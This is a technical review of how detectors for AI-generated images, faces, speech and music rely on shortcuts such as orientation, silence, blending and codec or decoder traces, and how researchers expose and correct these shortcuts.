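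Ricker and colleagues left out Synthbuster's Adobe Firefly images because they turned out to have been JPEGs before they were saved as PNGs. The new detector's largest lead over SimLBR was on those images, so compression may have contributed to that lead.

### Landscape and portrait

Orientation is a less obvious cue. Photographs contain more horizontal edges than vertical ones, and image processing adds further differences between the two directions. JPEG's standard quantisation table, for example, uses 10 for one horizontal frequency and 14 for the same vertical frequency. Lorch and Böhme (2024), in *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?*, found such asymmetries in 85% of the 1,169 distinct brightness tables in a large collection of users' photographs.

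Lorch and Böhme also showed that generation traces can have a direction. They turned each photograph by a random multiple of 90 degrees, so that the photographs as a group had no preferred direction, and made fakes by passing them through a generator's autoencoder. A detector trained on copies from Stable Diffusion XL was 100% accurate on images in the usual orientation. When they turned the test images by 90 degrees, accuracy fell to 67%. The detector still classified the photographs correctly but caught only 34.9% of the fakes. When they used DALL·E Mini's autoencoder instead, the detector still caught 97.9% of the turned fakes.

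The Stable Diffusion XL copies had a high-frequency pattern along the vertical axis of their spectrum but not the horizontal one, and the detector had apparently learned to recognize it only in that orientation. The pattern is real evidence of the autoencoder, but detecting it in only one direction is still a shortcut. A forger could exploit this by generating a scene on its side and then turning the picture upright.

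Lorch and Böhme did not find the cause of the pattern, and they tested only one detector design and one photograph collection, using uncompressed images. When Ricker and colleagues tested six other detectors on rotated images, rotation shifted the scores of real photographs slightly more than those of fakes, so the direction of the traces that generators leave cannot be the whole explanation.

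## Fake-image detectors that read the editing process instead of the edited content

Giving real and fake images the same format and size removes the differences that dataset builders introduce, but not the side effects of the software that made the fakes. These side effects matter most for inpainting, in which a user marks part of a picture and a generator fills it in. Many tools alter the entire image when only the marked area should change, so a detector can learn to look for the image-wide alteration instead of the new content.

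### How a local edit changes the whole picture

To edit a marked area of a photograph, a latent diffusion model first encodes the whole photograph into a latent code. The diffusion network rewrites the part of the code that corresponds to the marked area, and the decoder turns the complete code back into pixels. The pixels outside the marked area are therefore the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original, even if their part of the code stays exactly the same.

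In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu found that 43% of the total change in inpainted images lay outside the edited region. In one example, an edit to a nose also distorted the area around an eye.

In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) call an edited image fully regenerated if the software keeps the decoder's whole output, and spliced if it pastes only the edited region back into the original photograph. Chat-based tools often use full regeneration by default, according to *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025).

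### Why the round trip weakens fine detail

Nebioglu and colleagues explain the change in the background with a statistical argument. They treat a photograph x as the sum of its structure, such as objects and edges, and random sensor noise. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error does best if it outputs the average of all the photographs that share the same code z. The law of total variance splits the variation among photographs into two parts:

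Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

Var(E[x | z]) is the variation that the code captures, which the decoder can reproduce. E[Var(x | z)] is the variation among photographs with the same code, which averaging removes. If the code contains nothing about the noise, all the noise is in the second term, so averaging removes it.

The same reasoning applies to each frequency separately. Suppose coarse shading has a structure variance of 400 and a noise variance of 1, while the finest detail has a structure variance of 3 and the same noise variance. Losing the noise removes about 0.25% of the energy in the shading but 25% in the fine detail. A detector can therefore recognise the round trip by the shortage of energy at high frequencies.

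The argument requires that squared error dominate the autoencoder's training, and that the code capture the structure but be almost independent of the noise. Real autoencoders only approximate these conditions. Developers also train them to produce images that other networks score well, which can encourage invented detail. Nebioglu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is supported empirically but not guaranteed. They point out that shrinking the image eightfold in each direction leaves little room for noise in the code. The argument also covers only what the round trip removes, not the upsampling peaks that decoders add.

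The measurements support the main prediction. A round trip alone, with no diffusion, produced 97.3% of the change in the background's spectrum. Inpainting also destroyed the sensor-noise pattern that identifies an individual camera.

### Restoring the original background

Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether detectors relied on this change by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. This left the generated content unchanged, so a detector that recognised that content should still have flagged the image.

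The researchers built 30,000 triplets, each with a real photograph, a standard inpainted version and a version with the background restored. The photographs came from four collections, including faces, streets and indoor scenes, and three generators made the edits. All the images went through the same JPEG encoding. The median edited region covered about 4% of the picture, and 76% covered no more than 20%.

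The researchers tested 14 published detectors, as well as two commercial services on 1,000 images each. The table shows eight of these 16. Corvi2023 comes from the group that studied the spectra of diffusion images, and the makers of DDA and B-Free designed their training data to avoid biases such as file format. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard edits | Accuracy, background restored | Standard edits caught | Restored edits caught |
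|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| SPAI | 66.1% | 54.2% | 74.4% | 50.6% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |

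The five most accurate systems still classified nearly all real photographs as real, so their accuracy fell because they missed edits. UnivFD's accuracy fell little only because it had already missed most of the standard edits. Across all 16 systems, those that did better on standard edits generally lost more accuracy (rank correlation 0.95).

B-Free held up best, but its performance depended on the size of the edit. When the edited region covered up to 20% of the picture, B-Free caught 96.3% of the standard edits and 56.0% of those whose background the researchers had restored. Restoring the background lowered the share caught from 95% to 51% for regions of up to 5%, but only from 100% to 99% for regions above 40%. B-Free caught nearly all the small edits before the restoration, so their size alone does not explain the drop.

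B-Free caught 56.0% of the fakes with small edits and wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of real photographs. Its average accuracy across the two classes is about 77%, well above chance, so it must have found some evidence in or around the edited region. Nebioglu and colleagues describe its results on small edits as close to chance, but the 56.0% figure covers only the fakes.

### Does the test create unnatural images?

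An image with a restored background combines the decoder's output with original camera pixels, and may have a seam where they meet. Detectors might fail on such images only because the training data contained nothing like them. To check this, the researchers varied the generated content, the decoded background and the seam, and recorded how often Corvi2023 flagged each kind of image.

| Image | Generated content | Decoded background | Seam | Flagged as fake |
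|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | No | 1% |
| Real photograph after a round trip | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Inpainted image with the real content put back | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Standard inpainted image | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Inpainted image with the background restored | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Image edited by RePaint | Yes | No | No | 10% |

The round trip alone raised the share of photographs flagged from 1% to 91%, although they contained no generated content. Putting the real content back into an inpainted image also creates an unnatural mixture with a seam, but the detector flagged 88% of these images, so a mixture of sources doesn't prevent detection by itself. The rate fell sharply only when the decoded background was missing.

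RePaint works directly on pixels and keeps the original background, so its images needed no restoration and had no added seam. The low rate for RePaint fits the explanation but is weaker evidence, because RePaint's new content also lacks the traces of a latent decoder, so the detector might have missed it anyway.

Other checks support the same conclusion. Restoration reduced Corvi2023's accuracy from 94.9% to 56.1% when the input was only the background, but accuracy was about 75% with or without restoration when the input was only the edited region. Softening the seam raised accuracy on restored images only slightly, from 55.4% to 59.3%. Three common editing tools already preserve the background without any intervention, and Corvi2023's accuracy on their output was 56.7% to 58.1%.

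The result for the edited region alone shows that the region contains usable evidence, but the detector mostly failed to use it when an authentic background surrounded the region. This evidence may also be a decoder trace, because the decoder produced the new pixels. The test can show that a detector depends on the background, but passing it does not show that a detector recognises generated content.

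Other detectors also reacted to the round trip. DDA flagged 94% of the round-trip photographs, C2P-CLIP 68% and SPAI 61%. SPAI's 61% is less striking because its overall results imply that it also flagged about 42% of untouched photographs.

One control suggests that missing noise is only part of the explanation. The researchers smoothed inpainted images and added artificial noise with the statistics of real sensor noise. Corvi2023 still reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers attribute the difference between this result and the one for the restored images to fixed sensor and compression patterns that artificial noise cannot reproduce. Peaks left by the decoder could also explain it.

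The change in the background can also be visible. In one study, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of standard edits and 56.2% of restored ones, and wrongly judged 28.4% of real photographs to be edited. When the edit lay outside the most noticeable part of the picture, restoration reduced recognition by 15.5 percentage points for faces but only 0.6 points for indoor scenes. Participants had apparently noticed that the round trip distorted faces nobody had meant to edit.

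### How far retraining helped

Nebioglu and colleagues then trained detectors on images with restored backgrounds. The table shows accuracy for EfficientNet, a general image classifier, and for B-Free. The last column uses edits from FLUX.1, a generator that was not used in this training.

| Detector and additional training | Standard edits | Background restored | Background restored, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
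| EfficientNet, standard edits | 95.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| EfficientNet, equal mixture | 88.8% | 68.1% | 57.8% |
| B-Free, none | 97.4% | 81.1% | 54.9% |
| B-Free, standard edits | 99.1% | 62.8% | 53.2% |
| B-Free, restored edits | 84.2% | 84.7% | 61.2% |
| B-Free, equal mixture | 96.8% | 83.6% | 60.9% |

Further training on standard edits made B-Free worse at detecting restored edits, as one would expect if learning an easy cue interferes with learning a harder one. Training on restored edits helped, but no version exceeded 61.2% on the new generator. On small edits, this training raised B-Free's result only from 56% to 65%.

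The researchers conclude that new architectures are needed to close the remaining gap, because ten times as much data raised accuracy by only 7.5 percentage points. Their results show that accuracy improves slowly with more data of this kind. But they only retrained existing architectures, so it is still unknown whether a new one would do better.

### Finding the edited region

Some forensic programs try to mark the edited pixels in an image. Mareen and colleagues used six generators to edit 3,124 photographs and tested eight such programs on about a tenth of the collection. They scored each program with F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that were edited with the share of edited pixels that were marked. A perfect score is 1.

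| Program | Spliced edits | Fully regenerated edits |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

These three were the best of the eight on spliced images, where decoder output and the surrounding camera pixels have different traces. Full regeneration removes that difference because every pixel comes from the decoder. Detectors that judge the whole image can flag a fully regenerated image but can't show what changed, and many miss a small edit in an authentic background.

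Retraining on fully regenerated images raised MMFusion's average score on such images from 0.13 to 0.74. TruFor's score on edits in random places rose from 0.08 to 0.78. But when the training images came from a single family of generators, the detectors did poorly on edits made by other families.

The programs may also have learned where edits usually occur. Most datasets replace whole objects, so Mareen and colleagues also edited randomly placed rectangles. On spliced images, TruFor's score fell from 0.77 for objects to 0.72 for rectangles, and MMFusion's from 0.68 to 0.59, while CAT-Net's rose from 0.87 to 0.92. They infer that TruFor and MMFusion partly detect objects. The averages cover slightly different sets of generators, but TruFor and MMFusion were also less accurate on rectangles for two FLUX.1 models that made both kinds of edit.

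### Face-swap detectors and traces of blending

Most face-swap software generates a new face and blends it into an existing video frame. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, propose that leading face-swap detectors mainly look for traces of this last step. In alpha blending, each pixel of the result is

M × new face + (1 − M) × original frame

where the mask M is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it and may take values in between along the edge. The two sources differ slightly in colour, sharpness or noise, so the edge can be detectable even if the new face looks perfect.

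To separate the effect of blending from that of generation, the researchers used self-blended images. A program makes these by slightly altering a copy of a real face and blending it into the original photograph, without using a generator. The researchers tested detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos, on nine datasets whose fakes they had replaced with self-blended images. The detectors GenD and ForAda still reached average AUCs of 0.976 and 0.974. A third, FS-VFM, was less sensitive but reached 0.906.

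They also trained a network on FaceForensics++ with self-blended images added to one class or the other. Its average AUC over 15 datasets was 0.893 without these images, 0.911 when they were labelled "fake" and 0.828 when they were labelled "real". Training the network to accept blending in real images therefore made it worse at detecting face swaps. But it kept about five-sixths of its advantage over guessing, so it must have used other cues or still detected some differences between the two kinds of blending. With two other blending methods, the AUC fell less, to 0.882 and 0.873.

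In another experiment, the researchers brightened the faces in 178 real videos, pasted each face back into its own frame, and compared the results with real frames whose overall brightness they had also changed. When the pasted face had a sharp edge, GenD's AUC exceeded 0.96 with the face only 10% brighter. When the edge was blurred, GenD did as well only at a brightness difference of about 60%. FS-VFM again reacted less, and its AUC levelled off at about 0.75.

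Blending is a useful cue for face swaps. Yermakov and colleagues trained a detector, BlenD, only on real faces and self-blended copies. It reached an average AUC of 0.913 on 15 datasets of manipulated faces, compared with 0.904 for the best older detector in the comparison. The cue fails when software generates the whole picture. On entirely synthetic faces, another detector, GenD, had an AUC of 0.239, so it usually rated a generated face as more authentic than a real one. BlenD reached 0.715 on these faces, but only 0.550 on videos from LivePortrait, an animation system.

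These results are strong evidence that the detectors are sensitive to blending. The retraining experiment is weaker evidence that they rely primarily on it. Blending is also evidence of compositing rather than of AI, so a photographer who brightens a face could trigger a false alarm.

### Position and content bias in face detectors

*Exploring Unbiased Deepfake Detection via Token-Level Shuffling and Mixing* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two other patterns that face detectors can learn. Position bias is reliance on certain parts of the frame, such as the centre, even when they contain no forgery. Preprocessing can encourage this because it usually crops images around the face. Content bias is reliance on hair, clothes or backgrounds that happen to accompany the fakes in a dataset.

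Fu and colleagues saw both biases in maps of a vision transformer's attention. They chose to display maps with clear patterns, so these examples don't show how common the biases are. Attention to a region also doesn't prove that the region affected the decision.

A training experiment by Fu and colleagues provides better evidence. They rearranged blocks of each training image inside the network to make position less informative. They also exchanged 30% of the patches between images with the same label, which broke up the usual combinations of face and background. They trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on four other datasets.

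| Test dataset | AUC without either change | AUC with both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 0.907 | 0.931 |
| DFDC preview | 0.860 | 0.881 |
| DFDC | 0.783 | 0.812 |
| DFD | 0.931 | 0.955 |

The gains are consistent but modest. They fit the idea that position and content were misleading the detector, although such random changes can also improve a network by making the training images harder to memorise. The full method also trained the network to give similar outputs for the original and altered versions, which accounted for part of the gain.

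### Is a decoder trace a shortcut?

In *From Specificity to Generality*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) treat upsampling traces as legitimate evidence. They argue that existing face fakes contain upsampling traces, inconsistencies between the face and its surroundings, or both. They therefore made training fakes with only these two features, and a standard classifier trained on them worked well on unfamiliar fakes.

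A decoder trace can be a very reliable sign that an image is wholly generated. *Déjà VAE* measures how little an image changes when an autoencoder encodes and decodes it. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, this test caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's exact decoder. With near-identical decoders, it caught only 7% to 42%. The researcher identified the right decoder for one of the four, Stable Diffusion XL, only after the first choice had failed.

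The same trace is misleading in a photograph that someone has only re-encoded. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) finds that detectors tend to classify photographs as synthetic when they are saved with JPEG AI, a new image compression standard that uses neural networks. Mareen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that processing an authentic image with a generative model can have the same effect, even if the content doesn't change.

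Such false alarms could become common if neural compression becomes widespread. Suppose a website has 100 generated images and 900 photographs, and a detector catches 90 of the generated images and flags 1% of the photographs. About 91% of the flagged images are generated. Now suppose 180 of the photographs went through a neural codec, and the detector flags 91% of those, as Corvi2023 did after a round trip. The detector then flags about 171 photographs in total, and only about a third of the flagged images are generated.

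The disagreement is partly about what a detector should report. A decoder trace can show whether a file passed through a generator's decoder, but users usually want to know whether the content is authentic.

| Image | Where the decoder trace is | What is generated | What the trace suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated by latent diffusion | Whole image | Everything | Fake, correctly |
| Inpainted and fully regenerated | Whole image | The edited region | Fake, but not where |
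| Inpainted with an authentic background | Edited region | The edited region | Little evidence if the edit is small |
| Re-encoded photograph | Whole image | Nothing | Fake, wrongly |
| Generated directly in pixels | Nowhere | Everything | Nothing |

A decoder trace is fair evidence that a known decoder processed the file. Using it to judge whether the content is authentic is a shortcut. The rule works when every image is either an untouched photograph or wholly generated, but it fails on re-encoded photographs and small edits.

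Detectors vary in how strongly they react to the trace. In *Déjà VAE*, classifiers trained on generated images flagged only 15% to 25% of photographs that had gone through an autoencoder. Similar classifiers trained to treat such copies as fakes flagged 98% when they used intermediate layers of the same image network. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* reports preliminary evidence that adding JPEG AI images to the training data may reduce false alarms. A detector might learn to accept images from a compression standard's decoder and still flag those from a generator's, since even closely related decoders leave different traces. But it could not use the trace to tell a generated image from a photograph that had gone through the generator's own decoder.

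## Speech and music detectors: silence, codecs and decoder traces

Neural codecs process both genuine and generated recordings, so they cause the same problem for audio detectors that autoencoders cause for image detectors. Speech detectors also had a simpler shortcut, the length of the silence before and after the words.

### How silence came to indicate real speech

Much research on fake speech uses data from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges named after attempts to fool software that recognises people by their voices. The best-known part of the 2019 edition contains fakes from text-to-speech systems, which turn written words into speech, and voice-conversion systems, which make a recording of one person sound like another. The real recordings came from VCTK, a collection of English speech recorded in a chamber with very little echo, according to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019).

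These real recordings often have a long pause at the start or end, but text-to-speech output usually doesn't. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, explain that text-to-speech developers usually trim the silence from their training recordings because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the systems learn to start speaking at once. Voice-conversion systems work from an existing recording and keep its pauses. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, found that the median silence before the first word was 0.77 seconds in the real test recordings and 0.05 seconds in the fakes.

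Müller and colleagues trained a small network on a single number per recording, the length of the leading silence. It reached up to 85% accuracy and an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the test set. Its EER was 31.1% on the development set, which contains fewer kinds of fake with a distinctive silence length.

They then tested full detectors. Three neural networks had EERs of 5.9% to 8.3% on whole recordings, and 19.1% to 29.1% when the researchers trimmed the silence or gave them random 2.4-second slices. Slicing also removes other evidence, so the researchers tested the effect of silence more directly by training one of the networks on untrimmed recordings and trimming only the test set. Its EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

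RawNet2, an established detector, had an EER of 3.6% when trained on untrimmed recordings and 15.5% when trained on trimmed ones. Elabid and Arar point out that it is unclear from the 2021 paper whether the test recordings were trimmed too. Either way, RawNet2 did much better when it could learn from the silence. Adding the length of the silence as an input did not improve the other networks, presumably because they could already extract it from the sound.

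Silence can also be legitimate evidence. A recorded pause contains faint background and microphone noise, which a speech generator may not imitate well. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) masked the silent and spoken parts of recordings separately. The proportion of silence mattered most for detecting text-to-speech, while the content of the silence mattered for detecting voice conversion. Detectors retrained without silence still had difficulty with fakes with the silence removed, so retraining did not lead them to equally good evidence in the speech.

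The problem also affected the part of ASVspoof 2019 that tests whether someone has played a recording through a loudspeaker. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) found that many models used silence at the end of those recordings, and compared such a model to a "horse", a reference to the Clever Hans effect.

### What ASVspoof 2021 and ASVspoof 5 changed

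The organisers of the 2021 challenge kept the 2019 training data but made the test data more varied. They passed recordings through telephone codecs in one task and through media formats such as MP3 in another. They also added hidden test sets with the pauses automatically removed, including those between words. The ten best systems did substantially worse on these sets, especially on text-to-speech.

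The media-format task also included real speech from two collections missing from the training data, the Voice Conversion Challenges (VCC) of 2018 and 2020. The organisers' report, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), compares the winning system's errors with those of a rule that scores each recording only by its proportion of silence. The figures for the silence rule come only from uncompressed recordings.

| Real recordings in the test | Fakes in the test | Winning system's EER | Silence rule's EER |
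|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 15.6% | 37.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 only | All | 0.6% | 10.4% |
| VCC 2018 only | All | 23.4% | 44.2% |
| VCC 2020 only | All | 17.0% | 51.1% |

The winning system was almost perfect when the real recordings came from the familiar collection, even if the fakes came from the new ones. The leading systems gave fakes similar scores whatever their source, but gave the new real recordings lower authenticity scores. The silence rule also separated real ASVspoof 2019 recordings from real VCC 2018 recordings, with an EER of 11.9%. The organisers concluded that the detectors had probably learned to recognise real speech partly from the pauses in one collection. The collections differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in performance was due to silence.

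The real speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from crowdsourced recordings of about 2,000 speakers in varied surroundings, whereas earlier editions used studio-quality recordings of about 100 speakers (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2026). The organisers also applied codecs, including neural ones, to both real and fake test recordings (*Spooftral*, 2026), so the presence of compression alone doesn't indicate whether a recording is fake.

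On this test, the detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had equal error rates of 2.9% to 4.5% across codecs and 0.5% to 7.7% across synthesis methods. For this system, at least, the speech generator now matters more than compression.

Real and fake files can have different pauses even when the recordings are varied. *STOPA* (2025), which presents a database for tracing fake speech to its source, therefore trimmed the silence at both ends of each file and checked for differences in silence, peak volume, duration and energy.

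### Trimming the training data, the test data or both

Elabid and Arar measured the effect of silence in training recordings separately from its effect in test recordings. They left WavLM, a network trained on unlabelled speech, unchanged and trained small classifiers on the output of each of its 12 main layers. The training data were ASVspoof 2019 recordings with the silence at both ends either kept or trimmed. They then tested every classifier on both trimmed and untrimmed recordings. Trimming removed everything before and after the speech that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part.

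The second test set was In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from publicly available sources. The table gives the EERs for layer 4.

| Training recordings | Test recordings | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

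Trimming only the ASVspoof test recordings raised the EER of classifiers trained on untrimmed recordings by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The EER of classifiers trained on trimmed recordings changed by only 0.1 to 4.1 points, so the large increase arose because the first group had learned to rely on the audio that trimming removed.

Trimming only the test recordings raised the EER at layer 4 by 6.3 points, and retraining on trimmed recordings recovered 1.8 of them. The remaining 4.5 points are the difference between a classifier trained and tested with silence and one trained and tested without it. Some of that difference may come from losing legitimate evidence in the background noise, but much of it is probably because silence had inflated the benchmark score.

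The effect varied with the method of synthesis. In six layer-and-classifier combinations that the researchers examined closely, trimming both training and test recordings raised the EER for the text-to-speech system A10 by 16.7 to 24.3 points. Earlier work traced this to the system's acoustic model, which produces no silence at either end. Detection of the three voice-conversion systems changed little, and it improved for one of them.

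### Layer rankings and In-the-Wild recordings

Researchers often rank a network's layers by detection accuracy to find where it represents evidence that speech is synthetic. Trimming silence from the recordings changed that ranking. Layer 5 remained the best on ASVspoof, but layer 1 fell from sixth place to twelfth, with its EER rising from 3.2% to 16.0%, and layer 2 fell from fifth to tenth. About four-fifths of the pairs of layers kept their relative order, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58 between the two rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). A ranking on untrimmed recordings therefore partly measures how well each layer's output lets a classifier use silence.

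The silence cue was reversed on In-the-Wild, where the median leading silence was 0.00 seconds for real recordings and 0.24 seconds for fakes. A classifier that used only silence had an equal error rate of 18.8% to 23.4% on ASVspoof but 49.2% to 58.5% on In-the-Wild, no better than guessing.

This helps explain why trimming silence did not hurt the WavLM classifiers on In-the-Wild. Trimming only the test recordings changed the EER of classifiers trained on untrimmed recordings by at most 1.1 points. Trimming both training and test recordings lowered the EER for most layers, although the estimates are uncertain because the collection has only 54 speakers per class. At layers 6, 8 and 9, training on trimmed recordings lowered the EER by 2.5 to 5.4 points even when the test recordings kept their silence, although removing this shortcut had made the detector look worse on its own benchmark.

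Trimming at 40 decibels did not remove all of the cue. A classifier that used only the remaining silence still had an EER of 33% to 36% on ASVspoof. Stricter thresholds increased the effect and made layer 6 the best in most cases. The strictest threshold removed a median of 54% of each real recording, probably including some quiet speech, so those results reflect the loss of other evidence as well as silence.

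### Real speech that has passed through a neural codec

Many speech generators that use a neural codec's decoder are proprietary, so researchers often make substitute fakes by compressing real speech with a codec and then decoding it. *CodecFake+* (2025), for example, used 31 versions of 21 codecs to make training data this way. Both the substitutes and the generated speech are produced by a codec's decoder in the last step.

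A recording and a copy of it resynthesized by a codec contain the same words, speaker and pauses, so a detector that learns to call one real and the other fake has to rely on the marks of the codec. Codecs such as Google's Lyra also leave such marks on genuine calls when they compress them for slow connections. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) argues that either label can be reasonable for such copies, depending on what the detector is for.

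Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested how much this matters by passing the real and fake recordings of three speech datasets through seven neural codecs, keeping the original labels, and running seven published detectors on the results. The table shows results for five of the detectors, and its figures after compression are averages over the codecs.

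| Detector | Codec copies as fakes in training | ASVspoof 2019, original | ASVspoof 2019, compressed | In-the-Wild, original | In-the-Wild, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS | No | 0.2% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| CLAD | No | 1.1% | 6.9% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| W2V2-AASIST | Yes | 3.8% | 17.6% | 9.6% | 23.8% |
| MMS-300M | Yes | 0.7% | 29.5% | 2.5% | 38.4% |
| XLS-R-2B | Yes | 0.2% | 30.2% | 1.3% | 27.8% |

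On ASVspoof, the EERs of the detectors trained on codec copies rose much more than those of the other detectors. Ordinary compression had a much smaller effect unless it was very strong. With MP3 and similar formats, XLS-R-2B's EER on ASVspoof was 0.2% at 96 kilobits per second and 15.7% at 12. On a third dataset, FoR, neural compression raised XLS-R-2B's EER from 1.0% to 51.2%, which is no better than guessing.

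Abdullah and colleagues conclude that these detectors treat codec marks as a sign of fakery and so tend to flag genuine compressed speech as fake. The training method makes this likely, but the results support it only indirectly. An EER of 51.2% shows that the detector no longer separates real from fake, but not whether it would label everything fake or everything real at its usual threshold. The detectors also differ in size and training data, and the study did not train the same detector with and without codec copies. On In-the-Wild, XLS-R-SLS, which was not trained on codec copies, did almost as badly after compression as XLS-R-2B.

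The researchers also trained a detector to ignore codecs. They compressed both real and fake training recordings, kept the labels, and penalised differences between the network's representations of each recording and its compressed copy. On FoR, the average EER under neural compression was 9.8%, compared with 41.9% for the same network trained only on uncompressed speech. The average fell only from 6.9% to 5.2% on ASVspoof and barely fell on In-the-Wild, where the EER on uncompressed speech rose from 8.3% to 18.0%.

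This detector was also much worse at detecting speech from codec-based generators. Its EER on two collections of such speech was 31.3% and 23.1%, compared with 3.7% and 3.6% for XLS-R-2B. A detector that doesn't rely on codec marks works better on compressed calls, but lacks evidence that would help it recognise speech from codec-based generators.

### Real music and its reconstructions

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) built a detector around decoder traces to avoid confounding by genre or file format. All songs from the generator Riffusion, for example, come as MP3s at 192 kilobits per second.

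The researchers therefore took 25,000 real tracks from the Free Music Archive and passed each through nine autoencoder configurations. Three were versions of the neural codec EnCodec, three were versions of another neural codec, DAC, and one used the decoder of the music generator Musika. The last two reduced the sound to a coarse spectrogram, a chart of its frequencies over time, then estimated the missing phase to turn it back into sound. The researchers saved each reconstruction at the original track's bitrate, so the two differed mainly in the decoder's traces.

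Researchers trained a network with six convolutional layers on 0.8-second audio snippets and removed frequencies above 16,000 Hz, where MP3 compression might leave a cue. The network was 99.8% accurate on new tracks and their reconstructions. It also identified 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a generator that uses EnCodec's decoder, although it had never trained on generated music. This supports the idea that a detector can recognise a generator by its decoder.

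The researchers then altered the test tracks in ways an ordinary user could. The table shows accuracy on three of the reconstructions and on the real tracks.

| Alteration | EnCodec, 24 kb/s | DAC, 14 kb/s | Spectrogram, 512 bands | Real tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Pitch shift of up to 2 semitones | 1.2% | 1.7% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Playing time stretched by up to 20% | 72.5% | 79.2% | 72.2% | 99.4% |
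| White noise | 23.0% | 50.3% | 11.9% | 99.9% |
| MP3, 64 kb/s | 7.0% | 48.6% | 41.3% | 99.3% |
| AAC, 64 kb/s | 0.8% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 99.7% |

The detector's accuracy on all three EnCodec versions fell to about 1% after pitch shifting. This fits the earlier finding that decoders leave peaks at fixed frequencies, because pitch shifting moves those peaks. Changing the duration but not the pitch weakens the peaks without moving them, and the detector still identified most of those reconstructions. The spectrogram method leaves phase errors, which may explain why pitch shifting hardly affected detection of its output.

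### "Real" as the default answer

After pitch shifting, the detector classified almost every EnCodec track as real, whereas random guessing would have been right about half the time. Afchar and colleagues infer that it relies on traces of particular decoders and classifies a track as real when they are absent. The overall accuracy of 66.6% hides this pattern, because it averages the results for both classes. The detector correctly classified 99.4% of pitch-shifted real tracks but only about a third of all reconstructions.

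A second experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers retrained the network on real tracks and the output of one decoder at a time, then tested it on the other decoders. It usually detected output from other versions of the same codec, but its accuracy on unrelated decoders was often close to zero. For example, a network trained on the spectrogram method's output classified DAC reconstructions as real.

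The training data made this a natural rule to learn. Every fake contained traces of a known decoder, while the real tracks varied widely and shared no trace that the network needed to recognise. Matching the real and fake tracks in content and bitrate removed several shortcuts but could not prevent this one.

The researchers therefore warn against reading the detector's output as a percentage of AI content. Further training on altered tracks or on output from a new decoder reliably restored high accuracy, but the researchers expect new alterations and generators to keep appearing. They recommend updating detectors regularly, like antivirus software.

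The training method also carries the same risk as using codec copies to train speech detectors. All the training "fakes" were human performances, so the detector would probably classify a musician's recording as fake if it had passed through EnCodec.

### Detecting music at a different speed

Dugelay and colleagues designed a detector to withstand changes in speed, which are common in some musical genres and in videos on social media. Playing a track 10% faster moves a peak at 5,000 Hz by 500 Hz and a peak at 10,000 Hz by 1,000 Hz. On a logarithmic frequency scale, both move by the same distance, log 1.1, so the pattern shifts without changing shape. The detector slides a learned pattern along this scale and uses the best match as its score. The position of that match also shows how much the speed changed.

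The researchers compared it with an earlier detector that looks for peaks at fixed frequencies. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tracks that are AI-generated with the share of AI-generated tracks that the detector flags. The table gives results for Dugelay and colleagues' tracks from the generator Suno v5. In the altered sets, the tracks play at 0.7 to 1.4 times their original speed.

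| Training tracks | Test tracks | F1, fixed frequencies | F1, sliding pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | Original speed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Original speed | Altered speed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Altered speed | Altered speed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

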